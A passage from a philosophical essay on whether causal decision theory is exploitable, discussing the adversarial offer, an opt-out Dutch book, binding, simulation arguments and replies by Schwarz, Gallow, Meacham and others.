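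This is awkward for anyone who defends the causal theory by asking what the agent would have bound itself to beforehand, because the answer depends on how far back "beforehand" goes. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by using an evidential standard, on which a policy is best ex ante if it has the highest expected value given that the agent follows it.

Here the adversarial offer is worse for causal decision theory than Newcomb's problem is. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose genes have already led the predictor to leave the opaque box empty is stuck, and a causal theorist can fairly blame its circumstances. But at any time up to Tuesday, the buyer can save himself $0.25 by binding himself to decline, even if the seller made her prediction before he was born, because declining pays $0 whatever she predicted. Causal decision theory instead recommends that he spend his money on a contract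 to buy a box.

A seller who can predict which of two boxes a person will pick with any accuracy above one half can set a prize at which she profits, so even the little she might learn from genes could be enough. Programs are more vulnerable than people, because a seller might get hold of an old version of the code, and she could probably learn far more from that than from a genome.

### Rewriting the decision theory

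A program that can edit itself could replace causal decision theory with another decision procedure instead of just adding a rule about sealed boxes. One might hope that this more drastic change would protect it from every seller at once.

Suppose a causal program gets the chance to rewrite its decision procedure on Saturday. It chooses the new procedure by its effects, as it chooses everything else. If a seller is going to copy the code on Sunday, her prediction will be one of those effects, so the program installs a procedure that declines her offer. If another seller copied the code on Friday, the rewrite can't affect what is in her boxes, so the program sees no benefit in declining her offer and installs a procedure that buys from her. Some writers call the resulting procedure "Son-of-CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. It has to check when a predictor got her information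 before it decides what to do.

The Friday seller may foresee the rewrite. She could run her copy of the program forward, through Saturday's changes and on to Tuesday, and see it buy B2. She would then leave B2 empty. The program may even know that she ran the copy, though not what she saw. But while it considers which procedure to install, it treats the contents of her boxes as fixed, and some procedure that buys a box always looks at least $0.50 better than one that declines. It installs that procedure and loses $1. Choosing a whole policy at once would not help the program. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for their causal agent, this is equivalent to choosing one act at a time.

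The same problem arises between copies of the program. Suppose someone duplicated it on Friday, and the two copies will play a prisoner's dilemma on Tuesday without seeing each other's code. Each can rewrite itself on Saturday. Since they are identical and have the same information, they will make the same changes, and both would be better off if those changes made them cooperate. But neither copy's rewrite affects the other's, so each installs a procedure that defects.

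The program would be less exposed if it had rewritten itself earlier. If it had replaced its decision procedure on its first day of operation, the only remaining risk would be from predictors who knew something about it before then, perhaps from its designers' notes, which is the equivalent of a prediction made before a person's birth.

### Could the agent be part of the prediction?

Some philosophers deny that the agent's choice comes too late. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn holds that the agent decided before the prediction, even if it had never considered the question, because thinking about the question only reveals a view it already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion. In Neal's own version of Newcomb's problem, participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because thinking earlier might influence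 the prediction.

A better-known reply is that the agent may be a simulation. A predictor might simulate an agent to find out what it will do. The simulated agent would see the same boxes and have the same thoughts, so an agent in front of the boxes could not tell whether it was the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction.

Scott Aaronson and Neal had both suggested this by 2006, and Cooper and colleagues do the sum for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

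0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

With these prizes, it is enough for the agent to think it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the simulation. It doesn't need to believe that it can affect the past, because its choice affects either the prediction, if it is simulated, or which boxes it takes away, if it is real, but never both.

The calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. If an agent cared only about its own bank balance, and expected the predictor to switch it off after its choice if it was the simulation, it would have no reason to help the real agent. If it is real, it still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so causal decision theory would recommend taking both.

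The reply also needs a predictor who runs simulations. In August 2026 Neal argued that this is less of a problem than it seems, because causal decision theory gives the right answer whether or not the predictor runs them. A moderately accurate predictor can rely on statistical patterns, and an agent facing her should take both boxes. To be nearly perfect, she would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may always be. Neal adopts a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a process is conscious because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The simulation would then have experiences just like a real person's, so the agent could not know whether it was real or simulated, and causal decision theory would recommend taking only one box.

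This is a neat way to divide up Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help the buyer. A seller could be right three times in four using statistics alone, so the buyer has no particular reason to think he is a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues are more permissive, suggesting that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, whether or not that thing has thoughts. They also show how to represent a less accurate predictor. For example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time could toss a coin before deciding whether to fill the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. If it lands heads, she decides at random. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and goes by what the simulation does.

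Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then assign to being the simulation. The coin makes the case resemble Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. One school's reasoning gives a probability of one quarter, and the rival school's gives one third. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff by $249,250 if the probability is one quarter and by about $332,667 if it is one third, so the dispute doesn't affect which choice is better in Newcomb's problem.

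But the coin is only a way of modelling the predictor. If the seller actually bases her prediction on the buyer's exam results, the buyer would have to take seriously the possibility that he is a calculation in her spreadsheet, and it is hard to see why he should.

### What the simulation reply can and can't deliver

Cooper and colleagues mainly want to find out how far the approach extends beyond Newcomb's problem. They consider cases in which other parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, depend on the probabilities with which the agent takes each act. They prove that if this dependence has a well-defined rate of change everywhere, the agent can have beliefs about who it might be such that, if it expects to follow the best ex ante policy, causal decision theory gives it no reason to depart from that policy.

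Other policies may be acceptable too, including terrible ones. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 on a scale where mutual defection is worth 2 and mutual cooperation 3. If she has suitable beliefs about being simulated, causal decision theory permits that policy. It also permits always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is her worst possible policy and is worth about 1.68.

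The results also require the dependence to be at least continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can't cause a sudden jump in what the predictor does. They don't cover a predictor who fills the opaque box if the agent is certain to take one box but leaves it empty if there is any chance the agent will take two. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy acceptable. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense, roughly, if the agent gives some weight to being any exact copy of itself that might exist and none to being in a situation that could not arise.

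A more important assumption for the buyer is that the agent and its simulations can randomise independently of one another. When they can, the approach works even against a seller who runs four simulations and leaves both boxes empty unless all four do the same thing. The best policy against her is to buy a box about one time in twenty, for an average gain of roughly a cent, and this policy can be consistent with causal decision theory. But in the original adversarial offer, the buyer has no way to randomise that the seller can't predict.

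Cooper and colleagues use a slightly different version of the offer to show what happens when the buyer can't randomize independently of the simulation. The seller runs a single simulation of the buyer. If the simulated buyer takes a box, she puts $3 in the other one. If he takes neither, she puts $3 in one of the two at random. If the real and simulated buyers could toss separate coins to choose a box, the real one would find the money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. Since they can't, they always make the same choice, so any box the real buyer takes is empty and his best policy is to decline.

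Suppose the buyer expects to decline, but doesn't know whether he is the real buyer or a simulation. If he is the simulation, his choice doesn't matter, because the real buyer will decline and get $0 whatever the boxes hold. If he is real, one of the boxes has $3 in it, and buying either has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So causal decision theory recommends buying unless he is certain that he is the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a simulated agent's choice does matter, because he can make the real agent a millionaire by taking one box, and that possibility outweighs the extra $1,000 from taking both.

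The original offer is more tempting to the buyer because the seller fills both boxes if she predicts that he will decline. Suppose she predicts by simulating him. If he expects to decline and thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, he will value buying a box at $1. Cooper and colleagues also try dropping the requirement that a choice must still look best to an agent who expects to make it. This doesn't help in their version of the offer, because a buyer who gives any weight to being real would rather take a box than decline, whatever he expects to do.

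## Is paying to avoid the offer already a loss?

A buyer who hears about the boxes on Monday, after the seller has filled them, may have no way to bind himself, but he may still be able to pay her not to make the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such a payment in a second case, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The causal theorist is certain to lose money in this case, whereas he loses it only on average in the original offer.

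### Twenty cents to be left alone

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and fills the boxes by the usual rule. She will offer them on Tuesday at $1 each. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay. The buyer knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to anything he will do on Tuesday.

The causal decision theorist knows that if the offer goes ahead he will buy a box, though he may not yet know which. On Monday he still evaluates that purchase as the seller would, so he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday. He pays the $0.20 to cancel the offer because he expects this to save him $0.05.

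| On Monday | On Tuesday | What he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | No offer | −$0.20, for certain |
| Refuses | Buys a box | −$1 or +$2, averaging −$0.25 |
| Refuses | Declines | $0, for certain |

Refusing both offers would have left him $0.20 better off than paying, whatever the boxes held. A set of offers that leads an agent into a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and many philosophers see vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

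The seller would prefer him to refuse the opt-out on Monday, since she makes $0.25 on average from selling him a box and only $0.20 from the opt-out. The opt-out is more useful to a critic of causal decision theory, because it makes the buyer's loss certain. A causal theorist might dispute that the original offer loses money "in expectation", but a buyer who pays to avoid it has lost $0.20 whatever probabilities he assigns.

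Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a simpler way to guarantee the loss. The buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he makes it, so the seller could charge him a small fee to undo it. But a buyer who foresaw that he would pay the fee might not buy a box, which is why they put the extra decision before the offer. They also answer the objection that in a proper Dutch book the bookmaker knows no more than the victim. An outside predictor can fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed, so she knows only what the buyer knows.

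The buyer's choice on Monday is hard to fault. An evidential theorist who knew he would be using causal decision theory on Tuesday would pay the $0.20 too. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the trouble comes from the prospect of buying a box on Tuesday. A causal theorist who wants to escape the Dutch book therefore has to address Tuesday's purchase or explain why Monday's buyer isn't responsible for it.

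### When the seller also sells the binding

Cancelling the offer leaves the buyer with the same amount of money as binding him to decline it, so he will pay the same for either. This is a problem for the defence that he should bind himself early.

Suppose he hears about the offer on Saturday, before the seller has studied him, but she controls the only means of binding him. She can charge anything up to $0.25, the amount he expects to lose if he stays unbound. If she asks for $0.24, he accepts. He has then done everything the defence recommends, since he bound himself before the prediction and will never buy a box. He is still $0.24 poorer than someone who would have said no on Tuesday.

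The seller's task is also easier when the buyer pays to avoid the offer. She doesn't have to put up any $3 prizes or study a buyer who has paid. The buyer only has to believe that she could predict him if she tried. Her threat is credible because, if he refuses to pay, she can make the offer and earn $0.25 on average.

The amount he saves by binding himself therefore depends on who provides the contract. The figures below assume that an independent notary would charge $0.05 for a contract and that the seller visits either once or weekly for a year.

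| How the buyer protects himself | Cost for one visit | Cost for 52 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Free binding | $0 | $0 |
| Notary, one contract covering every visit | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Notary, a new contract each time | $0.05 | $2.60 |
| Seller, one contract covering every visit | Just under $0.25 | Just under $13 |
| Seller, a new contract each time | Just under $0.25 | Just under $13 |
| No protection | $0.25 on average | $13 on average |

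If binding is free, no money changes hands. If third parties sell binding, competition should push its price down towards the cost of drawing up a contract. The buyer still pays something, which an evidential decision theorist would not, but the seller has no reason to keep making offers to people who have bound themselves.

A single general contract saves the buyer money only if someone other than the seller of the boxes sells it, because a seller with a monopoly would charge as much for a year's contract as it is worth to him. The contract also has to cover whatever she offers next. A rule against buying sealed boxes wouldn't stop her from switching to envelopes, and a rule broad enough to cover everything would also block some honest bargains. If he has to pay separately to avoid each new offer, his losses have no obvious limit, because anyone who can predict him can make another one.

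Even free binding can leave an agent worse off if a predictor takes account of it. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a two-stage game in which a box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The agent can take that box, take it along with an empty one, or toss a coin to decide. He then bets on whether the prediction was right. On Schwarz's version of the causal theory, an agent who makes the two choices separately can settle on taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which earns $125. An agent who can fix both choices at once finds that plan unstable, so he tosses the coin and bets against the predictor, earning $75 on average. Schwarz concludes that an agent who could bind his later choice in this game should not do so.

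Paying for binding makes more sense in Newcomb's problem. Even if a monopolist charged almost $799,000 to bind an agent facing a 90% accurate predictor, the agent would still have about $101,000 on average. The adversarial offer has no prize to split with the seller, so binding can only return the buyer to the $0 he could have had by declining.

A causal theorist who pays the fee is more like a gambler who pays a casino to bar him than a householder who buys a lock. A defender might prefer the comparison with the lock, because nobody thinks the householder irrational, even though he is poorer than he would be in a town without thieves. But a burglar doesn't need the householder's agreement, whereas the seller can't take any money on Tuesday unless the buyer hands it over. An orthodox causal theorist also can't say, as the gambler can, that he is protecting himself from a lapse of judgement,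 because by his own theory the purchase he is paying to prevent would be rational.

### What changes between Monday and Tuesday

Causal theorists are used to wanting one thing before a prediction and another afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, they can explain the change by saying that the agent can no longer influence the opaque box once the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that explanation and add that evidential theorists need a similar one. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an evidential agent would pay to commit himself to taking one box, but after seeing their contents he will take both.

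Evidential agents will also pay to avoid a choice they expect to make later. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a small version of Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor. If the predictor expected the agent to take box L, L holds $100 and box M holds $110. If she expected him to take M, L is empty and M holds $10. The evidential agent prefers L, which he values at $90, to M, which he values at $20. But if someone told him what was in the boxes, he would take M, because it always holds $10 more. He would therefore pay $60 to avoid being told, leaving him with an expected $30. He could have kept the expected $90 by listening and taking L anyway.

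So the causal buyer isn't the only one who pays to stop himself from making a later choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that nothing relevant happens between his two decisions. Gallow's agent, by contrast, would have learned what was in the boxes. In the opt-out case, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either decision. Nobody touches the boxes on Monday night, and the buyer learns nothing new about them.

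The difference from Newcomb's problem is easier to see with all three days side by side.

| Would the causal agent pay? | Saturday | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: to be held to one box | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial offer: $0.20 to have the offer cancelled | Yes | Yes | No |

In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist changes his mind on Sunday, when the predictor makes her prediction. In the adversarial offer, he would pay the same amount for a cancellation before and after Sunday, because he values the coming purchase at −$0.25 both times. He changes his mind on Tuesday, when he can choose whether to buy and values the purchase at $0.50 or more. Even a buyer who bound himself on Saturday can't say that the prediction would have made the purchase attractive.

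Oesterheld and Conitzer say the change occurs because causal decision theory treats a present choice differently from past and future ones. They consider this inconsistency much worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, partly because it allows a Dutch book. People who defend other kinds of inconsistency over time often argue that nobody can exploit those inconsistencies for a sure profit.

A causal theorist could answer that the buyer's situation changes overnight, since on Tuesday he can control a purchase that he could only forecast on Monday. This is true, but gaining control over an act doesn't usually make the act look better. Oesterheld and Conitzer are cautious about judging a theory by a series of decisions, and say that philosophers need to work out what such cases show. They add that anyone who sets these cases aside still has to deal with the original offer, which involves only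 one decision.

### Does the theory really tell him to buy?

Schwarz replies that causal decision theory, properly stated, never recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the beliefs he held before he took his own choice into account. Schwarz thinks an act is rational only if it still has the highest expected value once the agent has settled on it. None of the buyer's three options meets this condition, so he can't rationally choose any of them.

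Causal theorists disagree about whether Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of the theory should be called orthodox. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz complains that he knows of nobody who has defended it, and he suggests calling it "strawman CDT" instead. Gallow replied in the comments that he had heard people defend it in conversation. Gallow himself uses "orthodox" for the view that an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest expected value at that time, whether or not it still looks best once the agent has settled on it. That view doesn't help the buyer, because at any given moment one of the boxes looks better to him than declining.

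Schwarz's alternative has worked against another Dutch book, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs him $1 if a predictor expected him to press it and wins him $1 if she didn't. He can also bet on the predictor, gaining $0.50 if she was right and losing $1.50 if she was wrong. If he does both, he loses $0.50 whatever she predicted. Ahmed argues that the causal theory tells the agent to do both if he thinks the predictor probably expected him to press. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that the agent shouldn't still think so by the time he has made up his mind. As he leans towards not pressing, he should become confident that the predictor foresaw it. He can then leave the button alone and take the bet, expecting to gain $0.50.

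The buyer has nothing comparable to settle on, so Schwarz advises him to remain undecided. An undecided agent still ends up doing something. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* describes one view on which a chancy process below the level of conscious choice selects the act. How well the buyer does then depends on whether the seller can foresee the result.

Suppose she can't. If the buyer is evenly torn between the two boxes, the box he takes is at least as likely to be full as empty, so he gains $0.50 or more on average. Neither box looks better to him than staying undecided, so his indecision is stable. He has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than the evidential theorist, who declines and gets nothing.

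Now suppose she can predict how his indecision will end, with her usual 75% accuracy. The box he ends up with is then empty three times in four, so being undecided is worth −$0.25 to him. But he doesn't know which box that will be, so if her mistakes are split evenly, he values firmly choosing either one at about $0.69. He therefore has reason to decide, but once he does, he has reason to change his mind. Schwarz accepts that in this case the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision.

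Schwarz says that declining is intuitively better than buying. If so, the buyer has no reason to pay on Monday. He would also understand the view that no option here is rationally permitted or forbidden. Paying the $0.20 would then make sense for a buyer who expects, for whatever reason, to buy a box. He sees little wrong with that, since the buyer would be protecting himself against a stupid purchase, much as the gambler does.

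Schwarz's reply is therefore strongest if the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, but Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that she predicts his choice correctly 75% of the time, however he reaches it. If she can foresee how it will end, Schwarz relies on an intuition about declining that doesn't follow from his version of causal decision theory. He admits he is unsure what the theory should say when no option is stable, and he would like its instructions for building an ideal agent to cover as many cases as possible.

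One rule he tentatively suggests, for a different case, would not protect the buyer. The agent looks for groups of options that seem better on average than the alternatives, supposing that he will choose from the group. He restricts himself to the best such group and may take anything in it if indecision among its members is unstable. If the buyer supposes that he will take one of the boxes, they look worth about $0.69 on average and declining looks worth nothing, so the two boxes together pass the test, while declining alone fails. The only other group that passes is all three options together, so whichever group the rule selects, it permits him to buy.

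Neal gives a reason to doubt that a seller could foresee how an agent's indecision will end. He considers a two-stage problem, related to Newcomb's, in which a display shows the agent's provisional choice and the agent can switch it by pressing a button until a hidden timer runs out. Whichever option he has chosen, the other looks better, so he keeps switching, and the outcome depends on exactly when he last pressed the button. A stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change the outcome. Neal argues that predicting such an agent's choice correctly even 80% of the time would require simulating him in detail. Forbidding him to randomise would amount to forbidding him to use causal decision theory. Neal leaves open whether the same is true of the adversarial offer.

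He may have a point about human buyers, although the success of computer programs at rock-paper-scissors suggests that people who try to be unpredictable often fail. A deterministic program can't escape this way, because its code determines how it dithers. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that a causal theory that requires stable choices works badly for agents who can't randomise.

The seller can also punish indecision. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version in which she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will leave his choice to chance. Predicting this is probably much easier than predicting what he will end up doing. Staying undecided between the boxes would then probably cost him the full dollar, and he would again have no stable choice.

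### Separate selves with one bank account

Gallow defends the core of causal decision theory without denying that it can lead an agent into avoidable losses. His example has three boxes, A, B and C, arranged in a cycle. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. The agent asks an assistant to fetch box A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and rules out C.

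With C unavailable, there is a 90% chance that the predictor expected A or B, and in either case B is worth $100 more than A. There is a 10% chance that she expected C, and then B is worth $200 less. On the causal calculation, switching is therefore worth

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70,

so the agent pays the $60. The same thing would have happened if he had first asked for B or C. His final box is worth nothing on average, so he loses $60 each time he plays, and he could have asked for B at the start for free.

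Gallow concedes that the causal theorist can't blame this on an unlucky environment, as he would in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who was indifferent between the boxes would keep his $60 in the same circumstances. Gallow replies that a person who can't bind his future selves is like a series of separate agents, each facing its own decision. Herders who share a pasture can ruin it even though each acts rationally in adding another animal. In the same way, Gallow says, a person's successive selves can each choose rationally and bring about a result that is bad for all of them. He calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons, which people who can bind themselves are lucky enough to avoid.

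The same reasoning would excuse Monday's buyer in the opt-out case. He pays $0.20 to keep Tuesday's buyer away from the boxes because he can't make him decline. Blaming the theory for the result would be no more reasonable than blaming it for what happens to the pasture.

Schwarz agrees that a series of rational choices can turn out badly, but he doesn't think this is a tragedy of the commons. In that tragedy, the herders ruin the pasture because each cares about his own animals. He argues that it could not arise if they all cared only about the total good of the community. Gallow's agent cares only about his total winnings at both stages, and so does the buyer on Monday and Tuesday.

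Schwarz thinks Gallow's case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor tends to give causal agents worse boxes. The box an evidential agent picks is usually empty, while the one a causal agent first picks usually holds a bill for $100. The adversarial offer is similar, since the seller fills both boxes only for buyers she expects to decline. But this can't excuse paying the $0.20, because the boxes' contents make no difference to a buyer who declines.

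Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant in which the two selves really are separate people. The buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, and he faces the boxes on Tuesday. They share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow standard causal decision theory. She pays. Their interests don't conflict, so the loss must have another source. They disagree about the purchase itself, which she values at −$0.25 and he will value at $0.50 or more, even though they have the same evidence about the boxes.

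## Is the theory at fault when an agent cannot bind itself?

Gallow excuses the causal theorist by pointing to a person's inability to bind his later selves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, gave an earlier and more general version of this defence. They describe agents who make a series of individually rational choices and end up much worse off than if they had refused every time. In their view such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". If they are right, the result is not an objection to the theory the agents followed.

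### Satan's Apple

In their main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and Eve's utility from each piece equals its size. Each wait between offers is half as long as the one before, so Satan makes all the offers in two minutes. Eve can safely accept any finite number of pieces, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units of utility.

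Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. When Satan offers her the first piece, she reasons that she will accept either finitely or infinitely many of the rest. If she accepts finitely many, taking the first piece won't get her expelled. If she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her whether or not she takes the first. Either way, accepting gains her half an apple, worth 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

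Now suppose Eve can bind herself before the first offer. She could commit to taking only the first ten pieces, which is worth 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. She has no best plan, because eleven pieces would be slightly better than ten, and so on, but any plan that stops somewhere keeps her in Eden. Causal decision theory therefore lets her bind herself to one of these plans.

An ordinary resolution to stop after ten pieces would not help her, because she can change her mind when Satan offers the eleventh, and the argument for accepting it is as good as it was for the first. If her binding left even a tiny chance of a lapse at each offer, she would still be ruined, a point that Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1.

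To make it seem less absurd that rationality could require an unbound Eve to get herself expelled, the three philosophers replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. The advisers decide at the same time and care only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason the same way about his own piece. God expels Eve, although no adviser has made a mistake. The advisers couldn't coordinate with one another, just as an unbound Eve can't coordinate her choices from one offer to the next.

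An evidential theorist might disagree about adviser 37. If the advisers think alike, his refusing piece 37 would be evidence that the others are refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that, as causal decision theorists, they can't accept this reasoning.

They also reject the suggestion that each of Eve's choices is rational but the series is irrational. They argue that people only ever face one decision at a time, so a norm that applied only to the whole series would never move anyone to act. Other philosophers dispute this. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* discusses the view that every basic requirement of rationality applies at a single time, and finds compelling reasons for and against it.

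### From Eve to the buyer

Meacham generalises the defence into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three philosophers confirmed to him that this was their position. He adds that the principle has to exclude theories whose recommendations depend on whether the agent can bind itself. Otherwise it would protect a theory on which people who can bind themselves should maximise expected utility and everyone else should minimise it.

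To cover the causal buyer in the adversarial offer, the principle would have to be about agents who cannot bind themselves before the prediction. The buyer would have kept his money if he could have bound himself on Saturday. But if his first chance comes on Monday, after the prediction, he binds himself to buy a box and loses anyway.

Without that change, the principle has an odd result in the opt-out case, where the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel the offer. Under the principle, the theory is not at fault for the $0.20 loss, because a buyer who could bind himself on Monday wouldn't pay it. He would instead commit himself to buying a box and lose $0.25 on average.

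Arntzenius and colleagues were also writing about infinite cases. They argue that a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets is no sign of irrationality, because someone can judge each bet favourable without being committed to judging the whole package favourable, as with Eve's pieces of apple. They leave open how much force Dutch books have in finite cases. The adversarial offer is a single choice among three options, so this argument is no defence of the buyer.

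The defence doesn't need infinitely many choices, however, since one of their own cases has only two. A player doesn't know the values of two lottery tickets, A and B. Whatever either ticket is worth, the other is worth more on average. If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, an average of about $4.57. The player learns A's value and may pay a cent to receive B's value minus A's. Officials then erase her memory of A's value, tell her B's, and let her pay another cent to receive A's value minus B's. She pays both times, the two differences cancel out, and she is certain to lose two cents. If she could have bound herself beforehand to refuse both deals, she would have lost nothing. The case involves infinity only because the lottery has no largest prize and each ticket's expected value is infinite.

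Meacham applies the principle to Reed Richter's variant of Death in Damascus, a case with no infinities. The man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him. Whenever he takes a few steps towards one city, he begins to think that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, thirsty and tired, before heading for the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at the start and walk there.

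In all three cases, the trouble comes from how several choices combine. But the buyer makes only one choice on Tuesday, and that choice alone loses him money on average. He is like a lone adviser with nobody to coordinate with. Even if Saturday's buyer counts as a second adviser, he wants Tuesday's buyer to decline, which Tuesday's buyer can do on his own.

The more general idea that some situations penalise rational agents does apply to single choices. Arntzenius and colleagues say they took their language from Gibbard and Harper's discussion of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent chooses once between two options. So a defender can apply the Binding Principle to the adversarial offer, but the example of Eve and her advisers gives little reason to think the principle is true there.

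### A different problem

Meacham thinks the principle is false even for Eve. An agent that gains the ability to bind itself gains new options, so it faces a different decision problem. A defender is right that the buyer would have been fine if he could have bound himself, but the critic was objecting to the advice he gets when he can't.

To support this, Meacham compares binding with randomising. Some causal theorists dismiss cases like Death in Damascus because the instability tends to disappear if the agent can leave the choice to chance. A man whose choice Death can predict almost perfectly will almost certainly die, but he survives half the time if he lets an unpredictable coin choose his city. Meacham objects that the coin changes the case. The man now has infinitely many further options, one for each way of dividing the probability between the cities, and Death can no longer foresee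 where he will go. The ability to randomise is useful, but so is omniscience, Meacham remarks, and nobody would ignore a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because it gives good advice to the omniscient.

The buyer in the adversarial offer would make money on average if he had an unpredictable coin, but that is no reason to think a buyer without one should buy a box. By the same reasoning, the money a buyer could save by binding himself on Saturday is no reason to think an unbound buyer is right to spend a dollar on Tuesday.

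Arntzenius, who helped develop the original defence, makes a similar point about coins in *No Regrets* (2007). He observes that people hardly ever have a suitable chance device, and that having one would amount to "a different decision situation".

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the view that they also need to be able to bind themselves. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who deny that being unable to bind oneself is a defect of rationality. If Schwarz is right, the unbound buyer is less than ideally rational, and one could blame his loss on that.

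But this defence would give the unbound buyer no advice. Meacham complains that decision theory would be much less interesting if it were limited to agents who can randomise, because people want to know how agents like themselves should act. The same complaint applies equally to limiting it to agents who can bind themselves.

### Could another rule have avoided the loss?

Meacham suspects that the Binding Principle sounds plausible because people confuse it with a weaker one. According to the weaker principle, a theory is not at fault for failing to avoid a bad result if no decision rule could avoid it without binding. For example, this would excuse any theory whose followers lose a dollar to a mugger who robs everyone he meets.

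An agent's inability to bind itself doesn't excuse causal decision theory in Eve's case, because an unbound agent could follow a rule that keeps her in Eden. Meacham proposes one such rule, which recommends whatever the agent would earlier have bound itself to do. The buyer doesn't need such an elaborate rule, because he can simply decline the offer. Evidential decision theory recommends declining, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem do too.

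The buyer wouldn't even have to follow one of those theories. A lifelong causal theorist who declined on a whim would keep his dollar, even if the seller had been certain he would buy.

An agent's inability to bind itself might still make a loss less embarrassing for its theory. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) compare two odd payments by evidential agents. In the first case, an agent facing Newcomb's problem pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box, much as Gallow's evidential agent would. In the second, a captive who may be tortured pays $1 to rig a warning light so that it will show red whatever his captors have decided, which makes a red light less alarming but doesn't affect whether they torture him. Isaacs and Levinstein find the first payment less troubling because it stops the agent from making a later choice that she can't otherwise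 control. By that standard, the $0.20 that the causal buyer pays on Monday is also less troubling than the dollar he spends on Tuesday, which doesn't protect him from any later choice.

### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can answer that the other rules avoid the loss only by recommending acts with worse effects. By declining, the buyer gives up the $0.50 or more that causal reasoning leads him to expect from buying the box more likely to be full. At least one box always holds $3, and buying it would have left him $2 better off than declining. Avoiding a loss is not enough to make one rule better than another, since a rule against ever spending money would avoid this loss too.

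*Why ain'cha rich?*, another of Schwarz's essays, gives the reasoning behind this kind of reply. He says practical rationality is about making the best of one's circumstances, so it is a mistake to compare people whose circumstances differ. He imagines a dinner at which the host serves a five-star menu to people known to be causal theorists and lets evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory. A fair comparison must hold fixed everything relevant that is outside the agents' control. In Newcomb's problem that includes the contents of the opaque box, and among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more.

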